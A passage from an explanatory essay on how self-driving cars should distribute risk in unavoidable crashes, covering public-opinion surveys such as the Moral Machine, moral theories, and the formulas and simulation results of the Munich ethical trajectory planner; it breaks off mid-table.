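The approach relies on the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure others. If a cyclist suddenly enters the car's lane, the car should do what it reasonably can to avoid him, but it still owes a duty to everyone else and may not save him by driving into someone in the next lane. The same reasoning protects the woman on the pavement, and presumably the passenger too, since drivers do not normally have a legal duty to crash into a wall for a stranger's sake. The taxi should therefore probably brake instead of swerving.

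That option has the most expected deaths. The approach also bases its standard on what we can reasonably ask of human drivers, and a car that can compare three trajectories in a fraction of a second might be held to a higher one. Gerdes and Thornton (2016) earlier asked whether engineers could design cars to follow society's ethical principles as well as its laws, which allows that the two may differ. An advantage of the duty of care is that people already live under it and broadly know what to expect from each other. It also directs attention to what happened before the emergency. If the pedestrians were on a crossing and had right of way, the taxi should have approached slowly enough to stop.

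### What the car cannot know

Some of these disagreements would change or disappear if the estimates were different. The table shows what the taxi does under each rule and which facts would change that.

| Rule | What the taxi does | What would change this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm minimisation | mounts the pavement | it brakes if each pedestrian's risk is below 25% |
| Passenger priority | brakes or mounts the pavement | any difference in the passenger's risk between the two |
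| Maximin | brakes | it mounts the pavement if each pedestrian's risk is above 50% |
| Protecting the uninvolved, defined by expectations | hits the barrier | it brakes if each pedestrian's risk is below 29.5% |
| Protecting the uninvolved, defined by "no action" | brakes | a clear space to steer into |
| Shifting risk to those responsible | hits the barrier, or brakes for reckless pedestrians | why the pedestrians are in the road, and why the passenger is in the taxi |
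| Duty of care | brakes | a clear space to steer into |

A car could easily estimate a pedestrian's risk at 40% when it is really 25%. In his book, Leben proposes estimating the harm to each person from the relative speed and angle of the collision, the person's protection and, where possible, their size and age, though the law may forbid some uses of personal traits. The car would use default values for whatever it could not measure. It would also have to predict where everyone will be, and Leben compares the growing uncertainty to a hurricane forecast, in which the area the storm might reach widens with time. The pedestrians may jump back, or a second person may be standing behind the bus shelter. If that person would also face a 50% risk, an 18% chance of someone being there would make the barrier as good as the pavement for a car that minimises harm.

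Better sensors would narrow these differences, but they would not settle whether a passenger should bear more risk than a pedestrian. Suppose they showed with certainty that braking would kill both pedestrians, that the barrier would kill the passenger and that the pavement would kill the bystander. Maximin and harm minimisation would then both rule out braking. Under maximin, the worst-off person dies whatever the car does, so Leben's tie-break compares the next-worst-off, who dies only if the car brakes. The two rules therefore disagree about the original crash because they treat unequal chances differently. Both would leave the taxi free to choose between the barrier and the pavement when the outcomes are certain, but Hübner and White would still forbid it to kill the bystander.

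## What do people want such machines to do, and how much should that count?

A company or regulator choosing between these rules might want to know which ones the public would accept. In 2015 the psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan asked 1,928 people in the United States about this in six online surveys. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints their paper, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), with notes.

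In one survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated the most moral way to program cars on a scale from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median answer was 85. Another survey varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger for a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians who would be saved.

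People were much less keen to own such a car. When they imagined riding with a family member, they still tended to think the car should sacrifice them both to save a larger group. But they rated their likelihood of buying a car that would do so at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. In another survey, people divided 100 points among several programs. They gave the program that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy.

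Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want everyone else's car to minimise deaths but are tempted to buy one that protects them. Governments often solve such problems by making everybody follow the same rule. In these surveys, though, average support for a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers stayed below the middle of the scale, even when the sacrifice would save ten lives. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

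The law might therefore lead to more deaths by delaying the switch to safer cars. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year in some country, and making them minimise deaths in unavoidable crashes would prevent five more. If the law delayed the cars by one year, it would take 200 years to make up the loss.

This argument assumes that people will do what they told the researchers they would do. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2015, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that attitudes might change. Most people who use one today hire it for a single trip and have no say in its program. Waymo does not publish the penalties that shape its cars' behaviour, yet Californians take about 51,000 driverless rides a day. These riders evidently accept not knowing what the car would do to them in such a crash. They might feel differently if a company advertised that it was willing to sacrifice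 them.

### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers came up with the Moral Machine, a website that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. Visitors saw drawings of two possible outcomes of a crash and clicked on the one they preferred. For example, the car might stay on course and kill a child, or swerve and kill two women. Each round had 13 choices. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported the results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), based on 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

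The choices differed in nine factors, such as the number of victims, their age and whether they were crossing legally. Each choice involved at least two factors, so the researchers could not tell from a single answer which one had decided it. In the example above, someone who saved the women might have cared about how many people died or wanted the car to stay on course. With millions of answers, the researchers could separate the factors. For age, they calculated how often visitors spared young characters and how often they spared elderly ones, averaging over the other factors, and took the difference.

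The table shows the differences as reported by Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*. The last column converts each difference $d$ into a rough share of choices, $(1+d)/2$. This assumes that every choice was between one type of character and the other.

| Visitors tended to spare | Difference | Rough share of choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| people over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
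| more lives over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| the young over the elderly | 0.49 | 75% |
| people crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 | 68% |
| high status over low status | 0.35 | 68% |
| the fit over the unfit | 0.16 | 58% |
| women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| those spared if the car stays on course | 0.06 | 53% |

Even the strongest preference was far from unanimous. Visitors saved the pets a fifth of the time, which seems unlikely if they all thought about it seriously, so some were probably just playing. The preference for pedestrians was weak, although Kauppinen, Berkey and the defenders of passenger priority all treat the difference between passengers and people outside the car as important.

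Awad and colleagues grouped countries with similar answers into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, the Eastern cluster contains many countries in the Far East, and the Southern cluster contains Latin America and countries with French influence. Visitors in the Eastern cluster gave much less weight to sparing the young, while those in the Southern cluster more strongly preferred to spare women and fit people. In countries with more economic inequality, visitors were more inclined to spare characters of high status. Awad and colleagues wanted policymakers to know how preferences differ, though not necessarily to follow them. Hölzer asks whether following them would require manufacturers to make a different version of the car for each country. He adds that too few people in Africa took part for an African cluster to appear.

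The visitors were volunteers who had found the website, and they may differ from their neighbours in ways that matter. A larger sample does not fix this, because it reduces random error but not the bias from who chooses to take part. Shariff himself told Scientific American, in *Survey Polls the World*, that nobody knows how choices in an online game translate into behaviour.

Visitors also knew things that a car would not. PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians* points out that they were completely certain of the characters' physical condition. According to Hölzer, current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. A manufacturer following the table would therefore have to leave out several of its rows.

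The website and the 2015 surveys also presented outcomes as certain, so their results are hard to apply to the taxi in the previous section. The taxi would reduce expected deaths from 0.60 to 0.51 by mounting the pavement instead of hitting the barrier. People in the 2015 surveys rated a car highly if it killed a bystander to save ten people, but poorly if it did so to save one other pedestrian. The taxi's choice is much closer to the second case, so we can infer little about what the public would want it to do from the large majority for saving ten people.

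### An option to treat people equally

Participants in the Moral Machine could not answer that the car should ignore a person's age or status. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this affected the results. They surveyed 2,352 people, in samples chosen to resemble the populations of the United States and Britain. About half had to choose between two programs, such as one that kills men to save women and one that does the reverse. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

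People who had to choose which group to save answered much like visitors to the Moral Machine, and 87.7% of them would save women rather than men. When they could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. Hölzer reports that the share who would save people of high status was 79.7% without that option and 12.7% with it.

The wording may have exaggerated the change. The first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, so some people may have thought nobody would die if the car treated everyone equally. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study, with 843 Americans, in which the third option was to decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering the trait in question. Most people still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). Support for ignoring age was 61.1%, down from 77.3% in the first study. A small majority, 53.1%, wanted the car to spare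 people who were obeying the law.

Paulo and Kirchmair (2025) write in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that 81.6% of people in Bigman and Gray's second study would save the larger group and 17.9% preferred equal treatment. They suggest that the preference for saving the larger group may be the most important finding in their book. In his review of the book, Hölzer objects that Bigman and Gray's supplementary table has these figures the other way round, with 81.6% for equal treatment.

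Paulo and Kirchmair are right, because the table reverses the figures. They report in their chapter with Möck that Bigman confirmed the mistake to them. Bigman and Gray's article also fits the corrected figures. It describes the result for lawfulness as the only substantial departure from the first study, in which 60.0% wanted to save more people and 39.7% preferred equal treatment. A rise in support for equal treatment to 81.6% would have been a bigger departure than any other. It would also be odd if mentioning death had made people less willing to save the larger group.

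Most people seem to want a car to ignore who the victims are but not how many there are. In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 people to choose between two cars. One car's choices depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people and whether the car would have to swerve, while the other's also depended on age, gender and status. Of these participants, 89.9% chose the first car.

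Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, answer that the Moral Machine did let some visitors express a preference for equality. After their 13 choices, they could open a page with a slider for each factor and move it to the middle if they thought the factor should not count. The 585,531 people who used the sliders still favoured saving the young, the lawful and the larger group. Equality was the most common answer for gender and fitness, where the original preferences had been weak, and also for status, where many people seem to have rejected a preference that their own choices implied.

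The sliders are weaker evidence about age than they seem, because each one started at a position estimated from the person's earlier choices. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suspect that people dislike contradicting themselves, so someone who had just saved several children instead of elderly people might hesitate to say that age should not matter.

### What equal treatment would mean on the road

*Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) argues that people want impartiality, meaning that personal traits have no influence on the car's decision. An impartial car that must hit either a man or a woman still needs a rule for choosing between them. It could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between hitting men and hitting women.

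In one study, 102 people were asked about a car with faulty brakes that had to hit one of two people: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, or a man or a woman. They answered each question three times, each time with a different impartial rule as a third option. They chose staying on course 76% of the time when it was offered, choosing at random 67% and alternating 61%. They chose an impartial rule in 90% of answers about gender, 74% about status and 41% about age.

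Staying on course was the most popular impartial rule here, although it hardly mattered in the Moral Machine. The two results are compatible, because people may want the car to swerve only for a good reason, such as saving more lives. Staying on course does not give everyone an equal chance. If a woman is in the car's lane and a man is on the other side of the road, she will die every time, while a coin toss would give each of them a 50% chance of surviving. Impartiality can also lead to unnecessary deaths. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman imagine a car that will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, but only one of them if it swerves left or right. They suggest limiting the random choice to the two swerves.

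The answers about age depend heavily on the options:

| Options offered | Save the young | Ignore age | Save more people | Ignore numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two sides only (Bigman and Gray) | 96.1% | not offered | 99.6% | not offered |
| "Treat equally" added (Bigman and Gray) | 22.2% | 77.3% | 60.0% | 39.7% |
| Third option mentions killing (Bigman and Gray) | 38.8% | 61.1% | 81.6% | 17.9% |
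| Third option is a specific impartial rule (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman) | 58.8% | 41.2% | not asked | not asked |

Most people favored saving more lives in all four versions of the question, but a majority favored saving the young in only two. The last row may not be the best estimate, because the sample was small and the scenes were as simplified as the others, with outcomes just as certain. Still, it is hard to say from this evidence that the public has a settled view about age.

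### How much authority does public opinion have?

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad and colleagues warn that the work of ethicists would be useless if citizens disagreed with their solutions. This is true in one respect, since a crash rule that puts people off safer cars may save nobody. But an unpopular rule could still be morally right.

John Harris, who devised the survival lottery, attacked the Moral Machine project in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). In a passage that Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair quote, he compares it to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people what they would prefer the answer to be. He argues that public morality has developed over a long time through history, art, literature and personal experience. He says the Moral Machine collected instant answers from uninformed people, as if they were playing a computer game, and so blurred the distinction between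 moral judgement and prejudice.

Harris also accuses the researchers of ignoring the law. In an English case from 1884, shipwrecked sailors killed and ate their cabin boy to save their own lives, and a court treated this as murder. In a different case, surgeons had to wait for a long and careful legal process before they could separate conjoined twins, an operation that would kill the weaker one. Harris thinks it is naive to suppose that a website could settle in advance when a car may kill innocent people.

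Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair reply that legislatures can change the law and, in a democracy, may draw on public preferences when they do, as long as the result respects constitutional rights. It would be circular to dismiss a preference as immoral just because it conflicts with a law that people might have good reason to change. They also point out that the sailors and surgeons faced particular emergencies, whereas a rule for cars covers a class of future crashes. The old cases are therefore a poor guide to what a legislature may decide, but this does not show that an online survey is a good one.

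Both majorities and philosophers can be wrong. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found no evidence that philosophical expertise makes people's verdicts on cases less sensitive to the order and wording of the questions. If expertise doesn't reduce this sensitivity, there is little reason to prefer a philosopher's immediate reaction to a crash case to anyone else's. Philosophers' arguments can still deserve more weight, because other people can check them.

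Harris's comparison with the flat earth is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a majority makes a crash rule right, but a weaker reply to the claim that people should have a say in the risks that others impose on them. Unlike the shape of the earth, a crash rule is a choice, and a company that changes its cars' behaviour changes the risk to everyone who walks near them. A survey is not consent, because the people at risk may not have taken part or may have voted the other way, but it is at least a way of asking some of them.

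Bonnefon's position is more modest than the one Harris attacks. He denies that the experiment was meant to decide by poll what cars should do. He included social status and fitness partly to make it obvious that nobody should program cars directly from the results. He criticized the German ethics commission, which advised against using personal traits, because citizens had no chance to voice their preferences even though the specialists disagreed. Patrick Lin likewise told Scientific American that the experiment's main value was revealing disagreements that need attention.

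Votes are least persuasive when a majority can shift a burden onto an identifiable minority. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair give the example of a population that is 70% elderly and votes to save the elderly over the young. The hypothetical town has a similar problem if only 10,000 of its 100,000 people ride in driverless cars. The other 90,000 could outvote them nine to one in favour of minimising deaths, which would make the majority safer and the riders less safe. The majority might be right, because fewer people would die overall, but that reason would be just as good if the vote had gone the other way. The size of the majority mostly reflects how few people ride.

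### Combining opinion with moral theory

In their book, Paulo and Kirchmair try to give public opinion some weight without letting it decide alone. They use a method that Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane call collective reflective equilibrium in practice. It adapts Rawls's idea that we should adjust our principles and our judgements about particular cases until they fit together. As Hölzer describes it, policymakers first filter survey results to remove preferences that come from bias or from poor survey design, such as giving respondents no option to treat people equally. They then compare the remaining preferences with the moral theories that philosophers take seriously. The better a policy fits both, the more support it has. When the result is unclear, Paulo and Kirchmair use human rights as a tie-breaker.

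Paulo and Kirchmair apply the method to age. The Moral Machine found a strong preference for saving the young, but 61.1% of people in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted the car to ignore age. Kantian ethics forbids distinctions based on personal features, whereas utilitarians would favour the young because they have more years to live on average. Since both the surveys and the theories conflict, Paulo and Kirchmair appeal to the human right to equality and conclude that cars should ignore age.

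Much depends on why an answer is discounted. It seems fair to discount one that disappears when researchers offer another option, as the preference for high status did, because people were not committed to it. Discounting answers because they conflict with a moral theory would be harder to defend, since the public would then influence the result only when it already agreed with the theorists.

Hölzer welcomes the method but thinks it is incomplete. Paulo and Kirchmair do not explain how to balance public preferences against theory, so the method risks merely adding the two together, whereas Rawls wanted each to correct the other. Human rights may not be an independent tie-breaker, because a ban on discrimination largely repeats what Kantian ethics contributed. Human rights may also rule out bad policies without determining which of the acceptable ones to choose.

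The taxi case shows how much this leaves open. Paulo and Kirchmair want cars to reduce risk above all, but also to save the greater number, respect traffic rules and limit active interference. On the estimates given for the taxi, mounting the pavement reduces the total risk most, but respecting traffic rules and limiting interference both favour braking. Hölzer thinks their list supports braking, but that depends on how far one trusts the estimates. Human rights to equal treatment don't help to choose between the three options, since none of them takes account of anyone's age, gender or status.

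## How is the distribution of risk written into a car's software?

Planning software chooses between trajectories by comparing numbers, so someone has to turn a list of aims like Paulo and Kirchmair's into arithmetic before a car can follow it. A group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) has published one method, including the code. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the planner, and Geisslinger's dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), gives the fullest results.

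In *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) chose to calculate risk, the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, rather than start from fixed rules of conduct. They argue that the same calculation works for passing a bicycle and for an unavoidable crash. Fixed rules, in their view, would have to cover every unusual situation separately and could conflict with each other.

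Ten times a second, the planner goes through four steps:

1. It generates many possible trajectories for the next two seconds and estimates the risk that each would create for every road user the car has detected.
2. It sorts them into four levels. From worst to best, these are trajectories the car physically cannot follow, those that lead to a collision, those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid ones.
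3. It takes the best level that contains any trajectories and calculates a cost for each of them.
4. The car starts to follow the cheapest one, and a tenth of a second later the planner begins again.

### Estimating each person's risk

The car cannot know where a cyclist will be in two seconds. A neural network predicts her most likely path and how far she may stray from it, and the planner uses this to calculate the probability $p$ of a collision at each moment. To estimate the harm, it first works out how abruptly the collision would change each party's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, the change is

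$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}\sqrt{v_A^2+v_B^2-2v_Av_B\cos\alpha},$$

where $m$ is mass, $v$ is speed and $\alpha$ is the angle between their directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car doing 30 mph hits a 75 kg man who is standing still, his speed changes by 12.8 metres per second and the car's by only 0.6.

The harm to each of them is then

$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}.$$

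$H$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with $\Delta v$. The team fitted the constants $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_{\text{area}}$ (which depends on where the impact falls) to American crash records, so that $H$ matches the probability of a serious injury. The constants for pedestrians and cyclists differ from those for people inside vehicles. The formula ignores age, gender and property damage.

The planner defines a person's risk from a trajectory as the highest value of $p \times H$ at any moment along it. Adding up the values from every moment would count the same collision repeatedly, because a cyclist who is in the car's way now will probably still be there a tenth of a second later.

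These estimates include only uncertainty about where other people will go. The planner assumes that the car has detected everyone and located them exactly, so the calculation omits any risk to a child whom the sensors miss. Geisslinger also points out that the predicted positions can extend past the edge of the road, where no vehicle could go, and that this makes the planner underestimate the chance of a collision.

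### Turning principles into costs

A trajectory is valid only if its risk does not exceed the maximum acceptable risk, $R_{\max}$. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed this limit and staying behind her would not, the car stays behind her, however much time it loses. The planner compares valid trajectories by adding up penalties for risk, lost time and discomfort. If no trajectory is valid, it compares them on risk alone.

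The cost of risk combines four principles:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

Each $w$ is a weight that someone has to choose. For $n$ road users, where person $i$ has risk $R_i$ and would suffer harm $H_i$ in a collision, the four terms are:

| Principle | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Least total risk | $J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i$ |
| Equal treatment | $J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert R_i-R_j\rvert$ |
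| Priority for the worst-off | $J_M = (\max_i H_i)^{\gamma}$ |
| Responsibility | $J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$ |

$J_B$ is the average risk, and $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between two people. $J_M$ is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Harm is never more than 1, so the constant $\gamma$, which is at least 1, makes this term smaller. The team calls $J_M$ maximin, but it differs from Leben's rule, which compares people's overall chances of survival.

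In the last term, $r_i$ is person $i$'s share of responsibility for the danger, which is at least 0 and less than 1. The planner assigns some responsibility to anyone who could be hit only if they went where the traffic rules do not allow, and to a driver who runs into the vehicle in front. It also assigns a little to everyone in a motor vehicle, because vehicles bring danger to the road. Subtracting $J_R$ reduces the weight of the risk to these people.

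The responsibility formula, as printed in 2022, seems to contain a slip. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the car will never try to increase the risk to a responsible person without any benefit. But the formula divides only $J_B$, not $J_R$, by the number of road users, $n$. With four road users, a pedestrian's risk adds $0.25\,w_B R_i$ to the cost, and if he is half responsible, $J_R$ subtracts $0.5\,w_B R_i$. Considering these two terms alone, the car would lower the cost by putting him in more danger. Dividing $J_R$ by $n$ as well would fix this.

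### The taxi's three options

The taxi in the earlier example can brake and probably hit two pedestrians, steer into a barrier and endanger its passenger, or mount the pavement and endanger a woman there. All three options would exceed any reasonable limit on risk, so the planner would compare them only by their cost of risk. Assume that it puts all three in the same level and that nobody is responsible for the danger.

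The formula for $J_M$ needs the harm separately from the probability. For simplicity, let harm be the chance of death if the collision happens. Suppose that the collisions with the pedestrians and the barrier are certain, so the harm is 0.4 for each pedestrian and 0.6 for the passenger. The woman might jump clear. If she has a 62.5% chance of being hit and the harm would be 0.8, her overall risk is still 50%. With $\gamma = 1$, the costs are:

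| | Brake | Barrier | Pavement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $J_B$ | 0.203 | 0.150 | 0.128 |
| $J_E$ | 0.265 | 0.300 | 0.252 |
| $J_M$ | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| Cost if $w_B, w_E, w_M$ = 0.53, 0.12, 0.35 | **0.279** | 0.326 | 0.378 |
| Cost if $w_B, w_E, w_M$ = 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.222 | 0.195 | **0.180** |

The taxi brakes with the first set of weights and mounts the pavement with the second. If we keep the first set but raise $\gamma$ from 1 to 10, the priority for the worst-off almost disappears for the pedestrians and the passenger but not for the woman, and the taxi hits the barrier, at a cost of 0.118. The value of $\gamma$ can therefore determine who is hit, though a public debate about crash rules would probably never get as far as discussing it.

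The first set of weights comes from an online survey in Geisslinger's dissertation. Participants answered nine questions, each comparing two ways of dividing risk between two people, and he calculated the weights that would fit their answers. He excluded people who had answered too quickly, which left 247 participants. About 80% were men, and most were German and in their twenties. The weights in the table are averages for this group, but individual answers varied so widely that he calls the result a compromise and not a consensus. The three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of the participants, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. This is some evidence that the principles capture how these people think about such choices, but the questions were designed around those three principles and so were unlikely to reveal a fourth.

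### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger ran the planner with these weights on 2,000 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection used to test planning software. Some are recordings of real traffic and others are dangerous situations designed by researchers. He also ran a "selfish" planner that minimised only the risk to its own car, a baseline that ignored risk, and versions that each followed a single principle. The table shows the total harm, measured on the scale from 0 to 1, across all the simulated collisions. The figures for other vehicles are calculated from his totals.

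| Planner | Own car | Cyclists and pedestrians | Other vehicles | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Least total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equal treatment only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

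Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner reduced harm to cyclists and pedestrians by 56% and increased harm to people in its own car by 6%. Geisslinger presents this as the intended shift of risk away from vulnerable people. But harm in other vehicles rose by about a third and total harm fell by only 2%, so the planner mostly moved harm from people outside vehicles to people inside them. Berkey would probably approve, since he thinks people in vehicles should bear more of the risk they create.

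The version that only minimised total risk protected cyclists and pedestrians almost as well, and had the lowest total risk. So most of the improvement seems to come from counting everybody's risk equally, and the terms for equality and the worst-off added little. Looking only at the worst possible harm was nearly as bad as ignoring risk, presumably because the planner accepts a high chance of a fairly bad crash to avoid a remote chance of a terrible one.

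None of these differences is very reliable. No single harm can exceed 1, so two or three severe collisions could account for the whole difference of 1.91 for cyclists and pedestrians. The other road users in the simulation also follow fixed paths without reacting to the car, so a driver behind it will run into it if it slows down, whereas a real driver would brake. For the same reason, Geisslinger could not test the responsibility principle.

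The fixed paths also affected his test of the maximum acceptable risk. Adding a limit of one in 100,000 per trajectory cut the total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but a stricter limit of one in a million cut it only to 12.73. A real car with a stricter limit would drive more cautiously or stop, but in the simulation stopping can cause a crash.

It is hard to say what the limit should be. Geisslinger, Trauth and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making*, tried to derive one by comparing driverless cars with other means of transport. The limit of one in 100,000 applies to two seconds of driving, so a car that was always exactly at the limit would be expected to injure someone seriously about once every 56 hours. Most driving is far safer than that, so the limit would rarely matter on an empty road. However, limiting the risk of each manoeuvre does not limit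 the total risk over many manoeuvres.

### When the principles conflict

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these can directly oppose each other. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) also reports a complaint that it is unclear how the team selected the principles, how the planner resolves conflicts between them, and how its decisions fit the law and public expectations.

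The formulas confirm the objection about conflict. Suppose one person has a 10% risk and another has 30%. Raising the first person's risk to 30% makes the two equal but helps nobody. It increases $J_B$ from 0.2 to 0.3 and reduces $J_E$ from 0.2 to 0, so with equal weights the planner would choose it. In general, whenever $w_E$ is more than half of $w_B$, the planner can reduce its cost by increasing the safest person's risk, even though nobody benefits. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their 2022 simulations. The survey weights avoid the problem only because the participants cared little about equality.

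This is a serious fault, since hardly any moral theory would recommend making one person worse off and nobody better off. Something like it may have happened in the simulations. The version based only on equality caused 5.42 more harm in its own car than the version that minimised total risk, and only 0.08 less harm to everyone else. A simple fix would be to discard any trajectory that, compared with another available one, is worse for somebody and better for nobody.

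Geisslinger's October 2023 dissertation partly answers the complaint about selection. He lists ten principles from the literature and explains why he left some out. He excludes consent because a car can't ask everyone's permission for a decision it makes ten times a second. He rejects random choice because it would be hard to justify not taking the trajectory that looked best. Kauppinen and Scharding could reply that a lottery is meant for cases where people disagree about what is best. When principles conflict, he weights them and adds them up, which always produces a decision but doesn't show that the decision is reasonable.

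### From simulation to the road

TUM's *Autonomous driving* (February 2023) announced that the team would test the software on the street with EDGAR, a converted Volkswagen van. The dissertation still describes these tests as future work.

Speed was one obstacle. On a single laptop processor core, the prototype needed about 107 milliseconds to predict what five other road users would do, and then 2.7 milliseconds for each trajectory. Even with 25 trajectories, that comes to about 175 milliseconds, but the planner has to finish in 100. The moral principles account for about 0.1% of the extra computation, and estimating the risks accounts for nearly all the rest. Geisslinger expects that a faster programming language and parallel processing would solve this.

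The code is public, and the online repository, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, explains how to rerun the simulations with the combined, selfish and baseline settings. This is an advantage over a verbal description because critics can change a weight and see the effect.

### Risk as other road users see it

Tolksdorf and colleagues think planners should also consider how the situation looks to other road users. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may detect that it has plenty of room, but the other driver does not know it is there. Their planner therefore estimates the risk of each possible collision twice, once using the car's uncertainty about what the other road user will do, and once using that road user's uncertainty about the car, as far as the car can estimate it. An "egoistic" planner minimises the first estimate, an "altruistic" one the second, and a "collective"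 one the average of the two.

In one simulation, the collective planner had to merge into a line of vehicles. When the other drivers could easily predict its movements, it accelerated into a narrow gap between the first two vehicles. When they could not, it slowed down and took a larger gap behind the second vehicle. Over 683 scenarios, also from CommonRoad, it reduced the risk cost for each of the others by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic planner, and raised its own car's by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic planner had the worst overall results, because it put its own car in much more danger without consistently reducing the others' risk any further.

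These percentages refer to the planner's own estimates, not to collisions, and a planner unsurprisingly does well on the quantity it was built to minimise. Tolksdorf and colleagues also had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, since methods for estimating it are at an early stage, and again nobody in the simulation reacted to the car. They say that the Munich planner ignores differences in how badly each side would be hurt. This claim seems mistaken, because the planner's harm formula gives a pedestrian struck by a car a far larger $\Delta v$ than the car.

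Their proposal raises a moral question that does not arise with the Munich planner. If a nervous driver and a calm one are in equal danger, should the car give the nervous one more room? That may be considerate, and surprising a driver can cause a crash. But frightening someone is a different wrong from injuring them, and averaging the two estimates treats fear and injury as the same kind of thing.

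### Checking trajectories against people's reasons

Suryana and colleagues do not propose a new planner. They score the trajectories that a planner has already produced by how well each one fits the reasons of the people concerned. In their test, a car is behind a cyclist who is riding at 5 km/h on a road with a double solid line, which forbids overtaking. No traffic is coming the other way. A policymaker wants the car to obey the line, the car's driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants space and does not want a car behind her for long. Each trajectory's score is

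$$S = B(w)\,(w_1F_1 + w_2F_2 + w_3F_3),$$

where $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$ measure from 0 to 1 how well it satisfies the three people, the weights $w$ say how much each person counts, and $B(w)$ falls to zero if anybody's weight is zero.

They compared staying behind with overtaking at a small, medium or large distance. With equal weights, the illegal overtake with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could switch the choice abruptly. For any given weights, the term $B(w)$, meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone, can't change which trajectory scores highest, because it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number.

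The result also depends on how the researchers translated people's reasons into formulas. They assumed, for example, that crossing the line a little is only a little bad, but a police officer might say that a car has either crossed it or not. It is also odd that counting the cyclist equally leads the car to leave her the smallest gap of all the options. Nobody asked cyclists whether they agreed. In a related study, *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts about overtaking a cyclist. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the traffic rules, so their answers hardly support leaving the smallest gap.

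### Ranking road users' claims

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that everyone near the car has a claim not to be hurt by it, and that the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. Designers also rank types of people by how important the public thinks it is to protect them. A "moral profile" determines how the car weighs its passengers' safety against other people's. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the highest-ranked person outside unless this would put its passengers at severe risk. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless this would put a higher-ranked person at severe risk. Risk is severe if the change in speed exceeds a set limit, such as 6.9 metres per second for a pedestrian.

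In one worked example, the car has to hit an oncoming vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian ranks highest and the car's own passengers lowest.

| Initial speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
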